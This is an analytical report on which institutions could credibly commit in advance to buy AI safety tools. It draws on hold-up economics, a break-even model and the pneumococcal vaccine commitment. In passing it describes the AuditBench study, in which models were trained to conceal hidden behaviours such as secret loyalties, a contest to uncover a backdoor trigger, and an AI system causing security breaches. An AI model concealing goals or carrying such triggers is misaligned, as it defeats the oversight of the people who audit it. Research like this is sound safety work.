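# Which institutions could credibly commit to buy AI safety tools years ahead

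## What is an advance purchase commitment for an AI safety tool?

An advance purchase commitment is a promise to buy a product that does not yet exist, or to subsidise its purchase, if it meets a stated standard. Economists developed the idea for vaccines against diseases of poor countries, where firms saw a need but no paying market. For AI safety tools, the difficult part is finding a buyer that developers trust to still pay when the tool is finished, which may take years.

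Suppose a firm spends three years on a tool that detects hidden objectives in AI models, meaning goals that a model acts on but does not disclose. Existing tools left room for a better product in early 2026. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) gave 56 language models hidden behaviours of 14 kinds, such as a secret loyalty or a habit of arguing against AI regulation, and trained the models not to disclose them. An AI agent that could only chat with these models identified the behaviour about 37% of the time, even with up to ten guesses. With the best tools, its success rate rose above 50%.

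But nobody has to buy what the firm makes. The most likely customers are frontier AI companies, which train the most capable general AI models (OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for example). In three years they may have built their own detector, or they may offer less than the firm's tool cost to develop. The firm's investors know this at the start. Under an advance purchase commitment, a buyer would sign a contract before the work began, agreeing to buy a set number of licences at a set price for any tool that finds, say, 80% of the hidden behaviours in a fresh set of models.

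### Grants, prizes, orders and pledges

Most research money is push funding, which pays for work in advance, whether or not it succeeds, while pull funding pays only for a verified result. The Center for Global Development, a Washington think tank, makes this distinction in a 2026 post on what donors newly rich from the AI boom could fund, and classifies advance purchase commitments as pull funding.

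A grant is push funding. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which tests advanced AI for the British government, announced in *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* that total funding for its grant programme had reached £27 million. The researchers who receive these grants keep the money even if their ideas fail, and nobody has promised to buy anything if the ideas work.

Prizes are closer, since they also pay on results, but the winner is paid once and has no further obligation. For example, the forum post *AI safety prizes* describes a $50,000 contest, run by the trading firm Jane Street and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, to work out the secret trigger planted in a publicly available model. A purchase commitment pays for copies or years of service, so the winner has to keep supplying something that people use. In *Advance Market Commitments*, Kremer, Levin and Snyder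 (2020) add a refinement from vaccines, which is to have users pay a small share of the price so that the sponsor doesn't waste money on products that meet the specification but that nobody wants. They also regard pull funding as a supplement to grants, which seems right for AI safety too, where much of the basic science is unfinished.

An ordinary order goes to a known supplier for something it already makes or knows how to make. An advance purchase commitment can also name one supplier, but economists call it an advance market commitment (AMC) when it is open to any supplier whose product qualifies. This openness matters when the buyer knows what it wants but not who will be able to build it.

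Other pledges have no legal force. In September 2026, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord on audits and internal controls (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, 2026). In December they agreed that each company is to hire an external auditor by the end of the month, but the pledges remain voluntary and the auditors' work has no deadline (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, 2026). The pledges may well bring business to auditing firms, but a firm with a half-built detector could not borrow against them or enforce them in court.

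### What counts as an AI safety tool, and why too few may get built

An AI safety tool is a product or service that tests, monitors, explains, secures or limits AI systems. BlueDot Impact trains people for AI safety work, and its *AI safety needs startups* lists several tools that a company could sell. These include interpretability tooling, which explains a model's behaviour from its internal workings; red-teaming as a service, in which outsiders attack an AI system to find its weak points; and monitoring for misuse. A tool can also be hardware. *AI safety prizes* suggests an AMC for devices that would restrict a data centre to running AI models, so that nobody could train new ones there. A theory of alignment or a policy paper doesn't count, however useful, because there is no product to deliver and test.

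Some AI safety tools and services already sell. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) estimates that the British market for AI assurance (services that measure and communicate how far an AI system deserves trust) had more than 524 companies and about £1.01 billion of gross value added in 2024. The case for a commitment therefore has to be that buyers pay too little for particular tools. The Center for Global Development's list of reasons why markets undersupply innovation gives some idea of which ones.

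The benefits of a product often reach people who didn't buy it. If a monitor stops an AI agent from attacking a hospital's computers, the hospital benefits, but the company running the agent buys the monitor and will pay only for the harm it avoids itself. In the centre's example from the pandemic, the capacity to make three billion courses of COVID-19 vaccine a year was worth an estimated $5,800 per course to the world, but buyers paid between $6 and $40.

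Safety tools are also easy to copy. The best-performing tools in *AuditBench* were fairly simple. A second model writes many varied prompts, the target model answers them, and the auditing agent reads the results. Sheshadri and colleagues published their models, agent and test framework for anyone to use, which helps safety research but makes it harder for a start-up to charge for the same method.

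The third problem is bargaining power, and it bears most directly on advance commitments. Take some invented figures. The detector costs $30 million to develop and $1 million a year to run for a customer. Before starting, the firm needs to expect at least $30 million above its running costs. After finishing, it has spent the $30 million whatever happens, and it does better to accept $2 million a year than to sell nothing. A large customer can work this out as easily as the firm can. Economists call this a hold-up problem, and Kremer and colleagues describe the consequence: a firm that foresees the low offer invests too little, or never develops the product. Frontier AI companies are few, so a tool that needs access to the insides of their models has only a handful of possible customers. (The centre also lists political and social pressure on prices, which is strongest in a crisis.)

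Nobody seems to have measured the size of the resulting shortfall. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a paper on insuring frontier AI, argues by analogy with other research that there is strong reason to suspect undersupply, because exploratory safety work has high upfront costs and its results spill over to others. The Information also reported, apparently in 2024, that corporate buyers were slow to pay young firms for protecting AI models, and that one of these firms, HiddenLayer, had annualised revenue of a little over $5 million. That evidence is about two years old, which is a long time in this market. Frontier AI companies also have their own reasons to want good tools, since they lose customers when a model misbehaves, and *AuditBench* itself appeared on Anthropic's research blog. The argument for a commitment is therefore strongest where the harm would fall mainly on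 outsiders, and weak for a tool that a company would buy anyway to protect its own systems.

### Five possible buyers, four tests

Five kinds of institution could plausibly make the promise:

- Government AI safety institutes know the technology at first hand, and governments are getting more access to it: in May 2026 the US government signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).
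- Public procurement agencies buy goods and services for the rest of government, with far larger budgets and long practice in writing contracts.
- Insurers that cover harm from AI would pay fewer claims if good tools prevented some of it.
- Philanthropic funders can, in the Center for Global Development's view, make promises that outlast annual budgets and election cycles more easily than governments can.
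- Consortia of frontier AI companies would be pooling orders for tools that they themselves use, much as the payments company Stripe and its partners have done for carbon removal.

To compare them one needs to know what makes a promise believable, and four tests cover most of it.

An institution's budget horizon is how far ahead it has money it is allowed to promise. For a public body, the limit is usually the appropriation, a legislature's permission to spend public money for a stated purpose and period. A detector that takes three years to build needs a buyer whose money lasts through those three years and the purchases that follow, so a good score is five years or more of funds already authorised or set aside. The Belfer Center's *Using Advance Market Commitments for Public Purpose Technology Development* similarly recommends AMCs for fields that can plan five to seven years out. Public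 funders of AI safety often have much shorter horizons. UK AISI, for example, warned applicants on its page for *The Alignment Project*, a £27 million grant programme, that it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026.

Enforceability is whether a tool developer (the firm or laboratory that would build the tool) can make the buyer pay once the tool meets the standard. Barder (2005) reported in *Making Markets for Vaccines* that a working group of economists, lawyers and industry experts concluded that generally accepted legal practice was enough to write such a contract for vaccines. A government can bind its successors this way, since governments routinely sign binding contracts. A commitment scores well if it is a signed contract that fixes the price, quantity and standard and that a court will uphold, while a speech or strategy document scores nothing.

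The third test is time inconsistency, which arises when a buyer makes a promise that is in its interest at the time but no longer is once the developer has invested. The $30 million example shows the simplest version, but a buyer might also be tempted to back out because a new government has other priorities, a cheaper rival product appears, or the buyer has a bad year. All institutions face some temptation, so a good score means that the buyer would gain little or lose a lot by backing out. Putting the money in escrow, where a third party holds it and releases it when stated conditions are met, leaves the buyer with much less to save by changing its mind.

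The last test is developer trust, which is whether a tool developer would invest on the buyer's word. This depends partly on the other three tests, but a buyer with money and a sound contract may still be unknown to the start-ups it hopes to attract, or known for paying late. The best evidence of trust is that firms have spent their own money on the strength of a similar promise from the same buyer and then been paid. Opinions in a consultation are much weaker evidence, because a firm can welcome a subsidy without committing any money.

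### How a promise fails

A developer who delivers a finished tool can go unpaid because the buyer lacks the money, refuses to pay, or says the product does not qualify. A foundation whose endowment has collapsed or an agency whose appropriation has lapsed may be unable to pay, and holding the money in escrow protects well against this. A buyer that has the money may still cancel, delay or try to renegotiate the price, though a court can deal with an outright refusal to pay.

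Neither helps much when the buyer disputes the result. The forum post *Pulling on AI safety with money* describes a competition run by XPRIZE, a foundation that holds large technology contests. The organisers changed the rules midway, and many teams dropped out. Several of the remaining teams met the objective criteria, but the judges rejected them, and XPRIZE awarded no grand prize even though the money was available throughout. *Creating Markets for New Vaccines Part II* (Kremer 2000) argues more generally that, given suitable legal language, a commitment's credibility depends mainly on its rules for eligibility and pricing, and much less on whether the funds sit in a separate account.

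This is probably the most serious of the three dangers for AI safety tools, because the standard is so hard to write. Sheshadri and colleagues found that tools which reliably turned up evidence of a hidden behaviour when tested alone often failed to help the agent doing the audit, because the agent used them too little or could not separate useful evidence from noise. A developer's tool could therefore pass one reasonable test and fail another. A deeper problem is that researchers planted the hidden behaviours in these test models through narrow extra training. *Would this change your answer?* (2026), a paper on evaluating explanations of AI behaviour, treats it as unclear whether a tool's gains on planted behaviours carry over to ones that arise naturally. A buyer might refuse in good faith to pay for a detector that scored 80% on planted objectives but found nothing in a real model.

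Standards can also become outdated. *AI safety prizes* gives the example of sparse autoencoders, a method for breaking a model's internal activity into readable features. The method has lost favour among researchers, so a buyer whose contract specified it would now be paying for the wrong thing. Standards for hardware are easier to specify, since engineers can state in detail what a device for restricting data centres must do. Either kind of contract needs an independent adjudicator to decide whether a product meets the promised standard, and the developer has to trust both the adjudicator and the buyer.

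### No such commitment yet

Searches up to early December 2026 found no large, binding advance purchase commitment for AI safety tools, although a frontier AI company could have an unannounced contract with a supplier. The publicly known funding takes other forms. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) lists the sources of finance for alignment research as philanthropic foundations, government grants and the AI companies' internal budgets. The British government's £11 million fund for new assurance methods is also push funding, because it pays for development. The Center for Global Development proposed pull schemes worth $10 billion to $12 billion to the new AI donors, ranging from antiviral drugs to a vaccine against methane from livestock, but none were for AI safety.

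The centre counts only a handful of AMCs in any field since the first, for pneumococcal vaccines, began in 2009. Much of the evidence on who keeps such promises therefore comes from vaccines, carbon removal and a British commitment to buy new AI chips. This evidence applies fairly well to budgets, contracts and the temptation to back out, which depend more on the buyer than on the product. It applies less well to the standard a product must meet, because a clinical trial can show whether a vaccine works, while no test of comparable authority exists for a tool meant to detect hidden objectives in AI models.

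## What must a tool developer believe before investing?

A tool developer must judge now whether a buyer will pay in, say, three years. The buyer will decide later, after the developer has spent its money and built the tool. Economists have studied this situation since the 1970s, and their main finding is that the developer should worry even about a buyer whose promise is sincere.

### Why good intentions are not enough

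Kydland and Prescott's *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) gave the problem of time inconsistency its standard form. In one of its examples, a government would prefer that nobody built houses on a flood plain, and might announce that it will never pay for dams there. But once the houses are there, building dams is better than letting them flood. People who foresee this build their houses anyway, and the government then builds the dams.

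Their other example, patents, is closer to a purchase commitment. Once a product has been invented, society benefits most from letting everyone copy it, because the invention already exists and a monopoly only raises its price. A government that always chose the best policy from that point on would never honour a patent. Inventors would foresee this and invent less.

The mathematics is short. Let x be the amount the developer invests, y the amount the buyer later pays, and S(x, y) the value of the outcome to the buyer. A buyer that chooses y after the investment takes x as given, and looks for the point where

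∂S/∂y = 0.

By then the payment is only a cost, so in practice the buyer pays as little as the developer will accept. A buyer that could fix y in advance would solve

∂S/∂y + (∂S/∂x)·(dx/dy) = 0.

The extra term is the value of the additional investment that a higher expected payment attracts. (Kydland and Prescott's own version has a second private decision, which I leave out of these equations.)

 

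The two answers agree only if investment does not respond to the expected payment, or if the buyer gets nothing from the investment.

Kydland and Prescott stress that even a later decision-maker that weighs the whole future correctly can do the wrong thing, because nothing makes it count the effect of its choice on decisions that other people made earlier. A rough idea of how the buyer will behave is enough to deter the developer from investing. However, the two-period version leaves out reputation, which gives a buyer that hopes to make more such promises a reason to keep this one.

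### Hold-up

Hold-up is the same difficulty in a negotiation between two parties. Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2020), in *Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines*, built the first formal model of an AMC around it. In their model, a vaccine firm spends money on research and factories before it bargains with a donor that buys for a poor country. If the talks fail, neither side gets anything. If they succeed, the firm receives a share β of the gains, where β is between 0 and 1 and represents its bargaining power. The gains are calculated without subtracting what the firm has already spent.

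Let c be the cost of making a dose, κ the cost of the capacity to make it, D(p) the quantity the donor wants at price p, and β the firm's share of the bargaining power. If the donor and the firm were a single organisation, it would install a capacity of D(c + κ). A separate firm without an advance market commitment (AMC) installs only D(c + κ/β), because it bears the whole cost of the capacity but receives only part of the gains. A firm with half the bargaining power, for example, behaves as though capacity cost twice as much. The firm builds nothing as β falls towards zero, and installs as much as the single organisation would if β is 1.

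Research costs probably matter more than capacity for most safety tools because software is cheap to copy, but the bargaining works the same way. If a finished detector of hidden objectives is worth $100 million to its only customer after running costs, a developer with a tenth of the bargaining power gets $10 million for it, no matter how much it spent developing it.

When Kremer and colleagues add an AMC to their model, they assume the donor's money sits in escrow. They find that their basic AMC gives the firm no incentive to invest if the donor can redirect the money, but that letting the firm sue over the diversion restores the incentive. They also consider a purchase guarantee, which lets the firm sell on the promised terms without asking for the donor's agreement again.

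A product that still needs research requires a larger subsidy than one that is nearly finished, and its requirements are harder to specify in advance. In their shorter paper of the same year, Kremer and colleagues point out that politicians may put little effort into a promise whose benefits arrive only after they have left office, while firms with nearly finished products have the most reason to lobby. A promise is therefore most useful, but also hardest to get, for a product such as a detector that is three years away.

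### The investment condition

How much trust does the developer need? A developer that cares only about expected profit should go ahead if

p · d · [q·V + (1 − q)·M] ≥ C

where

- C is the cost of developing the tool, all of it spent at the start;
- p is the chance of technical success, meaning that the tool works well enough to meet the standard;
- d is the discount factor, or the value today of a dollar that arrives on delivery (after t years at a yearly rate r, it is 1/(1 + r)^t);
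- V is the promised payment, after running costs;
- q is the developer's belief that the buyer will pay V for a tool that meets the standard;
- M is the value of the tool without the buyer, which could come from other customers, from a lower price that the buyer offers after backing out, or from selling the firm.

Anything that leaves a developer unpaid after it has delivered, such as an adjudicator wrongly rejecting a working tool, lowers q, not p.

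Solving for q gives the break-even belief, the lowest probability of being paid at which investing is worthwhile:

q* = (C/(p·d) − M) / (V − M)

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Development costs $20 million, takes three years, and has a 40% chance of technical success. The buyer promises $100 million, the tool is worth $10 million without the buyer, and the discount rate is 15%.

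At 15% a year over three years, the discount factor is about 0.66. Only two attempts in five succeed, so to justify spending $20 million now, the developer must expect a working tool to bring in $50 million in present value, or about $76 million on delivery. The break-even belief is (76 − 10)/(100 − 10), or about 73%.

The less a developer trusts a buyer to pay, the more the buyer must promise. If the developer is 95% sure of being paid, a promise of about $80 million is enough. If it is only 50% sure, the buyer must promise about $142 million for the same tool. Even a buyer that fully intends to pay bears this extra $62 million cost if developers don't believe it. Raising the promise may not work, because the developer knows that a buyer gains more by backing out of a $142 million promise than an $80 million one. I therefore expect promising more money to be a poor substitute for trust.

 

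Suppose next that the buyer's funding must survive three yearly renewals, each with a 90% chance. Then q is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 72.9%, which is just too low because the developer would expect to lose about $100,000 on its $20 million. q is the same for a buyer with secure funding if three other failures each have an independent 10% chance, such as a change of policy, a dispute over price and a mistake by the adjudicator.

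This narrow shortfall assumes that the developer spends all $20 million at the start. If it instead spends the money in three equal yearly instalments and stops as soon as a renewal fails, its expected cost falls to about $16 million in today's money, against expected receipts of about $19 million. Yearly funding is therefore less of a problem when the developer can see trouble coming before it has spent all its money.

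The break-even belief moves a long way when one input changes and the rest stay as they were:

| Change | Break-even belief |
|---|---|
| None | 73% |
| Delivery after one year | 53% |
| Discount rate of 25% | 97% |
| Chance of technical success 60% | 45% |
| Chance of technical success 30% | No belief is high enough |
| Tool worth nothing without the buyer | 76% |
| Tool worth $50 million without the buyer | 52% |

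With a 30% chance of success, the developer needs to expect about $101 million on delivery, which is more than the buyer has promised. Making the buyer more credible would not make that project worth the investment, and a grant for the early research would help more. The discount rate matters nearly as much, since an investor who wants a 25% annual return would need to be almost certain of payment.

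A buyer will not know these inputs exactly, so it must choose whether to risk offering too much or too little. For vaccines, Kremer and colleagues advise paying more than the expected cost, because an offer slightly below the firm's minimum means no vaccine, while one slightly above it wastes only a little money. In the example, an $80 million offer from a buyer with 95% credibility attracts a developer that puts its chance of success at 40%, but a developer that puts it at 35% needs about $91 million and stays out. The advice assumes that benefits far exceed costs, which is well established for vaccines but only plausible for AI safety tools.

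### Who builds safety tools, and who pays for them

The market provides more direct evidence about M than about any other input. In 2025 and 2026, investors and larger firms spent heavily on some kinds of safety tool, mostly on products that protect companies' own AI systems.

HiddenLayer's revenue was still small around 2024. In September 2026 it raised $100 million, and it plans to spend part of it on securing AI coding agents (Arghire, 2026, *HiddenLayer Raises $100 Million for AI Runtime Security*). In the same month, AIR Security raised $50 million for a firewall that checks for malicious instructions in the add-ons AI agents use (Townsend, 2026, *AI Agent Firewall Startup AIR Security Emerges From Stealth With $50 Million*). The customers for such products are the thousands of ordinary businesses that use AI agents, so no single buyer can force worse terms on the developer after it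 has invested.

Larger firms are also buying the developers. The security company CrowdStrike agreed in November 2026 to buy Fiddler, which records and explains what AI agents do, and Dreadnode, which runs more than 100 known attack methods against models and agents. CrowdStrike did not disclose the prices, but Otto (2026), in *CrowdStrike moves to acquire Fiddler and Dreadnode*, cites reported figures of $400 million and $95 million. Palmer (2026), in *Cybersecurity M&A Roundup*, described bringing AI tools in-house as a theme of much of the year's dealmaking.

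Frontier AI companies are among those buying tool developers. OpenAI (2026) announced in March that it would buy Promptfoo, whose software finds weaknesses in AI systems during development, and build the software into its platform for corporate AI agents. Promptfoo had raised $23 million in total, and investors had valued it at $86 million in July 2025, according to Futurum Group's *OpenAI Acquires Promptfoo, Gaining 25% Foothold in Fortune 500 Enterprises*. It had 23 staff, and teams at more than a quarter of the Fortune 500 used its product. In October, Anthropic bought Opaque Systems, whose technology lets AI systems work with sensitive data while the hardware protects that data (Kovacs 2026, *Anthropic Acquires Confidential AI Startup Opaque Systems*).

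Goodfire is the most interesting case because its field, interpretability, is much closer to the detector in the example. *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research* reports that the company raised $50 million in April 2025 from investors including Anthropic. In February 2026 it raised another $150 million at a $1.25 billion valuation. Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*, which announced the second round, lists as partners Microsoft, the Mayo Clinic and two biology organisations, the Arc Institute and Prima Mente. Some of the work it describes is about safety and reliability, such as halving the rate at which a language model makes things up. But it gives equal weight to scientific discovery, and its leading example is a new class of Alzheimer's biomarkers that Goodfire found by studying the inside of Prima Mente's model.

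In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's own AI caused security breaches. While staff tried to understand them, Sam Altman and other OpenAI leaders spoke several times with Goodfire, and OpenAI explored buying it for more than $5 billion, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*. That is over four times Goodfire's February valuation.

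### What the deals show about M

For agent security, M can be large. In the worked example, a developer would invest with no promise if the tool were worth $76 million without the buyer, and Dreadnode's reported price is higher than that. An institution that committed in advance to buy this kind of product would probably be paying for something that firms would build anyway.

These prices overstate the value of a single tool, though. A purchaser also gets staff, customers and other products, and a venture valuation reflects expected growth, not money the developer has received. M assumes that the tool works, so it should exclude technical failures, but the average should include working products that found no purchaser, which rarely make the news. SecurityWeek, a trade publication, counted only 13 deals involving AI companies among the 426 security takeovers it tracked in 2025, up from eight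 the year before.

M is also the tool's value after the promised buyer has failed to pay. If the buyer backed out because it built its own version, or because a cheaper rival appeared, other customers will offer less for the same reasons. A developer should therefore set M below the going market price.

Goodfire's history suggests that M for interpretability has risen, but for reasons that may not help a detector of hidden objectives. A hospital that wants biomarkers has no use for such a detector. OpenAI's interest came after a serious incident, and a developer can't count on another one happening the year its tool is ready. A general interpretability firm can earn money elsewhere and build the detector as a sideline, but its investors will ask why it should spend $20 million on a product with three or four possible customers. So the low M in the example looks reasonable for tools that need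 access to the insides of frontier models, and for hardware that nobody would install without a rule or an agreement. A commitment would add most for these tools, and their developers would most need to trust the buyer.

Takeovers raise a separate problem for a buyer that wants an independent tool. If a frontier AI company owns the firm that makes a detector, its rivals may hesitate to give the detector access to their models, and outsiders may doubt the results. The buyer would have to specify whether its purchase commitment still applies if the developer is sold. The effect isn't always so bad. OpenAI said it would keep improving Promptfoo's free, open-source version, according to SecurityWeek.

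### If AI does much of the research

AI that automates research would change nearly every term in the condition, most simply by speeding up development. If the tool took one year to build, the break-even belief would fall from 73% to about 53%, and funding would have to survive only one renewal. At 90% per renewal, a yearly budget would then easily meet the condition it narrowly missed before. If automation also halved the cost to $10 million, the developer would need to be only about 21% sure of payment.

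In the vaccine model, the developer has some bargaining power because neither side gets anything if talks fail. But a buyer with the same AI as the developer might be able to rebuild the detector itself. If it can do so for $5 million once it has seen that the method works, a deal saves it only $5 million, and a developer with a tenth of the bargaining power gets $500,000 instead of $10 million. If other customers can copy the tool as easily, M is close to zero.

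This raises the break-even belief only a little, from 53% to about 57%, but it has a larger effect on whether the buyer will pay. A buyer that can rebuild the tool in a few weeks can break its promise, save almost the whole $100 million and still have a detector, whereas a buyer that could not replace the tool would lose something by breaking its promise. So although shorter development means that a developer needs less trust in the buyer, being able to copy the tool cheaply also makes the buyer less trustworthy. Which effect is larger depends on whether the buyer has its own engineers and access to models. A frontier AI company has both, while an insurer usually has neither.

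Substitutes are already common for simpler tools. The Agent Security Index, an online directory, listed 102 products for securing AI agents in November 2026. Of these, 42 were open source, and 28 belonged to a larger company or had been acquired. Microsoft, Amazon and Google each compete with start-ups by offering a service that screens prompts for attacks. However, a free substitute is not always a full replacement. According to the directory, the developers of LLM Guard, an open-source scanner, stopped maintaining it in July 2026. A company that relied on it now has to maintain the code itself or buy something else.

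A rival developer that copies a tool can do as much harm as a buyer that copies it. Under an AMC, a second firm could copy the first detector and claim part of the money. Kremer and colleagues warn that, for distant products, rewarding a series of entrants weakens the incentive to be first. In the one-year example, the developer must expect $57.5 million on delivery. If the second firm takes half of the $100 million, the first can collect only $50 million and should not invest, even if it is certain the buyer will pay.

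## How did the pneumococcal vaccine commitment persuade firms?

The first AMC was for vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis. When donors pledged the money in 2007, the World Health Organization (WHO) estimated that pneumococcus killed more than 700,000 young children a year in developing countries. A vaccine against the strains common in rich countries already existed, and vaccines that also covered the strains in poorer countries were in late-stage trials.

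Michael Kremer and Rachel Glennerster proposed AMCs in 2004 for diseases such as malaria, which had no vaccine. The following year, a working group at the Center for Global Development turned the idea into a practical scheme. Kremer and colleagues recount that the group recommended AMCs both for products far from completion and for nearly finished ones, where the main difficulty is getting firms to build enough factories. The donors chose a nearly finished product for the first AMC.

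### The terms

Donors paid a premium on a firm's first doses, and in exchange the firm agreed to keep supplying the vaccine at a lower price, as Snyder, Begor and Berndt explained in *Economic Perspectives On The Advance Market Commitment For Pneumococcal Vaccines* (2011). The early price was $7 a dose. At least $3.50 came from the AMC fund, and the rest came from the country using the dose and Gavi, an alliance that pays for vaccines in poorer countries. Once a firm had used up its share of the fund, it had to keep selling at the lower price, which Gavi capped at $3.50. An independent committee could raise the cap, mainly for inflation.

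A firm that promised to supply a share of the target of 200 million doses a year was entitled to the same share of the $1.5 billion. In the first round, in 2010, GSK and Pfizer each promised 30 million doses a year for ten years. That was 15% of the target, which entitled each to $225 million, enough to pay an extra $3.50 a dose for roughly the first 64 million of its 300 million doses. Kremer and colleagues explain that the money was tied to promised capacity because, with a simple subsidy per dose, a firm without competitors could build a small factory and still collect the whole fund, only more slowly.

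However, nobody guaranteed to buy all 300 million doses. The standard supply contract is in Gavi's *Deed of Amendment and Restatement* (2011). It required UNICEF, the UN children's agency, which bought the vaccine, to order at least 20% of the promised annual quantity in the first year, 15% in the second and 10% in the third. After that, UNICEF had no duty to order anything. For a firm promising 30 million doses a year, the guaranteed orders came to 13.5 million doses, worth about $95 million out of possible sales of nearly $1.3 billion. The firms therefore had a guaranteed price but carried most of the risk that countries would not want the vaccine.

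### What made the promise believable

Each donor signed a grant agreement with the World Bank. Italy, Russia and the Gates Foundation paid on a fixed annual schedule, while the UK, Canada and Norway paid when the Bank asked for money to meet forecast needs. The payments appear in Gavi's *Advance Market Commitment for Pneumococcal Vaccines Annual Report* for 2019 and in the Gavi report for the year before:

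| Donor | Pledge ($ million) | Paid by end of 2018 | Paid by end of 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 635 | 588 | 635 |
| United Kingdom | 485 | 422 | 455 |
| Canada | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Russia | 80 | 72 | 80 |
| Norway | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Gates Foundation | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Total | 1,500 | 1,382 | 1,470 |

The agreements guarded against a donor refusing to pay, and donors kept to them even though Italy, Britain and Canada all changed government during the decade. By the end of 2019, only $30 million was still unpaid, which Britain had to pay on request.

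The World Bank made the $1.5 billion offer itself and undertook to pay on the donors' schedule even if a donor paid late or defaulted. This protected manufacturers against the risk that the buyer would run out of money. The donors paid in over many years and the Bank's own balance sheet covered the gap, so the arrangement was not quite escrow. Few institutions could do the same, which is one reason the Center for Global Development now wants a standing institution to run AMCs.

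Gavi's role was to keep buying the vaccines, mostly from its ordinary purchasing budget. By the end of 2019 it had spent about $3 billion of its own money on them and related costs, roughly 70% of the total, while the AMC fund had supplied about $1.2 billion. The price was also fixed in advance, so Gavi could not demand a discount once firms had built their factories. While the offer was open, Gavi and the Bank could not give any manufacturer better terms, so firms had no reason to hold out for a better deal.

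Disputes could still arise over whether a product qualified. The WHO drew up a target product profile, which set requirements such as the strains a vaccine had to cover, and an Independent Assessment Committee approved it. After that, the committee could change the profile only if no manufacturer could meet it in time, and could never make it stricter. The XPRIZE teams had no such protection when their organisers changed the rules midway.

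The committee also judged each vaccine. Nobody could appeal against its rulings, so donors could not overturn an approval and firms could not contest a rejection. Approval was not automatic. GSK's vaccine, which came in an unusual two-dose vial without preservative, at first qualified only for Kenya, according to Boston Consulting Group's *The Advance Market Commitment Pilot for Pneumococcal Vaccines* (2015), a Gavi-commissioned evaluation. The other countries had to wait until 2011, after an assessment in Kenya.

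The contract let Gavi and the World Bank suspend payments to a manufacturer, and eventually cancel, if they both agreed that the scheme was irreparably falling short of its objectives. That test is vague, and a nervous investor would have noticed it. The manufacturers' main protection was that neither institution could use the clause alone.

### How many lives did it save?

The usual summary is that by 2020 the AMC's vaccines had reached more than 150 million children and saved an estimated 700,000 lives. Both figures seem to come from Gavi's report for 2018. The figure for children is too low, because the report projected 149 million by the end of 2018 and Gavi later revised that number to 184 million.

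The second figure is a projection from late 2018, not a count of deaths. Gavi gets such estimates from a consortium of modellers managed from Imperial College London, whose models combine vaccination coverage with estimates of how much disease there would be without vaccination. Boston Consulting Group used two older models of this kind and estimated that 230,000 to 290,000 deaths were prevented through 2015. That range reflects the difference between the two models, and the true uncertainty could be wider.

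More importantly, these models compare the vaccine with no vaccine, so they give the AMC credit for children whom Gavi would have vaccinated anyway. To isolate the AMC's contribution, Kremer and colleagues compared it with the vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea and which Gavi bought over a similar period without an AMC. Pneumococcal coverage in Gavi countries caught up with the world average almost five years faster than rotavirus coverage did. They calculate that 67 million fewer infants would have received the pneumococcal vaccine if its coverage had risen at the rotavirus vaccine's rate.

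This evidence is useful but limited, because it rests on one comparison vaccine. Pneumococcal vaccine also had a strong WHO recommendation, and earlier campaigns had made governments aware of the disease. The final evaluation, Gavi's *Mécanisme pilote de garantie de marché du vaccin conjugué contre le pneumocoque* (2021), found it plausible that demand would have been high without an AMC. Kremer and colleagues had helped to design the scheme, and *Unjournal Evals*, a summary of outside reviews of their paper, recommends further checks on the estimates. Kremer and colleagues accept that nobody knows what would have happened without the AMC. They argue that the vaccine was so cost-effective, at about $83 per year of healthy life gained, that even a small chance of having sped it up would justify the AMC.

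### Did firms invest because of it?

The advance market commitment (AMC) mostly did not persuade firms to do new research. Boston Consulting Group found that it had very little influence on when vaccines reached the market. Both successful products were already at an advanced stage in 2006, and they arrived about when their makers had expected before the AMC existed. The scheme's defenders can fairly say that choosing a nearly finished product was never meant to speed up development. One exception was the four-dose vials that Pfizer and GSK each developed for poorer countries. These required new formulations and clinical studies, and the final evaluation gives the AMC much of the credit for them.

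There is better evidence that the AMC led firms to expand their factories. GSK and Pfizer together invested about $500 million in capacity, and annual supply to Gavi countries rose from 3 million doses in 2010 to 150 million in 2017. The firms had already planned some of this expansion, but Boston Consulting Group concluded that each expanded further because the AMC raised early revenue and made it likely that they would sell enough doses to lower the cost of each one. The test of developer trust requires this kind of evidence.

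In its first three rounds, UNICEF deliberately ordered less than the forecasts called for, to reserve money for a third manufacturer that would compete on price. As a result, GSK and Pfizer expanded capacity less aggressively than they might have. Shortages delayed the vaccine's introduction in some countries, most of all in 2012 and 2013. The third vaccine, from the Serum Institute of India, qualified for the programme about five years late. Kremer and Glennerster had originally proposed concentrating the reward on one supplier, with a price cap instead of competition.

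The price drew the most public criticism. Activists argued that $3.50 was more than a dose cost to make, and the MSF Access Campaign (2020), run by the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières, judged that the AMC had expanded supply but failed to meet all its objectives. Kremer and colleagues answer that the price should be compared with the lowest one firms would have accepted, which nobody outside the firms knew. They considered a price of $2 instead. If the money saved could buy a year of healthy life elsewhere for $1,638, the lower price would have been better only if the risk of the firms refusing it was below 1.5%. That threshold depends heavily on the assumed cost of a healthy year, and rises to 25% if the cost is $150.

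The donors probably overpaid somewhat. Both firms stayed in when the price fell to $2.90, and Kremer and colleagues concede that at least one would probably have accepted less from the start. How the price fell matters more to a tool developer. Campaigners and purchasers put pressure on the firms after they had built their factories, which is when the theory of hold-up predicts trouble. Yet Gavi kept to the contract. In 2017, for example, it obtained a lower long-run price from one manufacturer by agreeing to buy more doses that year.

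Gavi lost some trust over quantities, which the contract left mostly open. The demand forecasts it made with UNICEF were persistently too high, and purchases peaked at 164 million doses a year by the end of 2019, short of the 200 million target. According to the final evaluation, manufacturers bore unexpected costs for holding stock and lost confidence in the forecasts.

### Why late-stage products are an easy test

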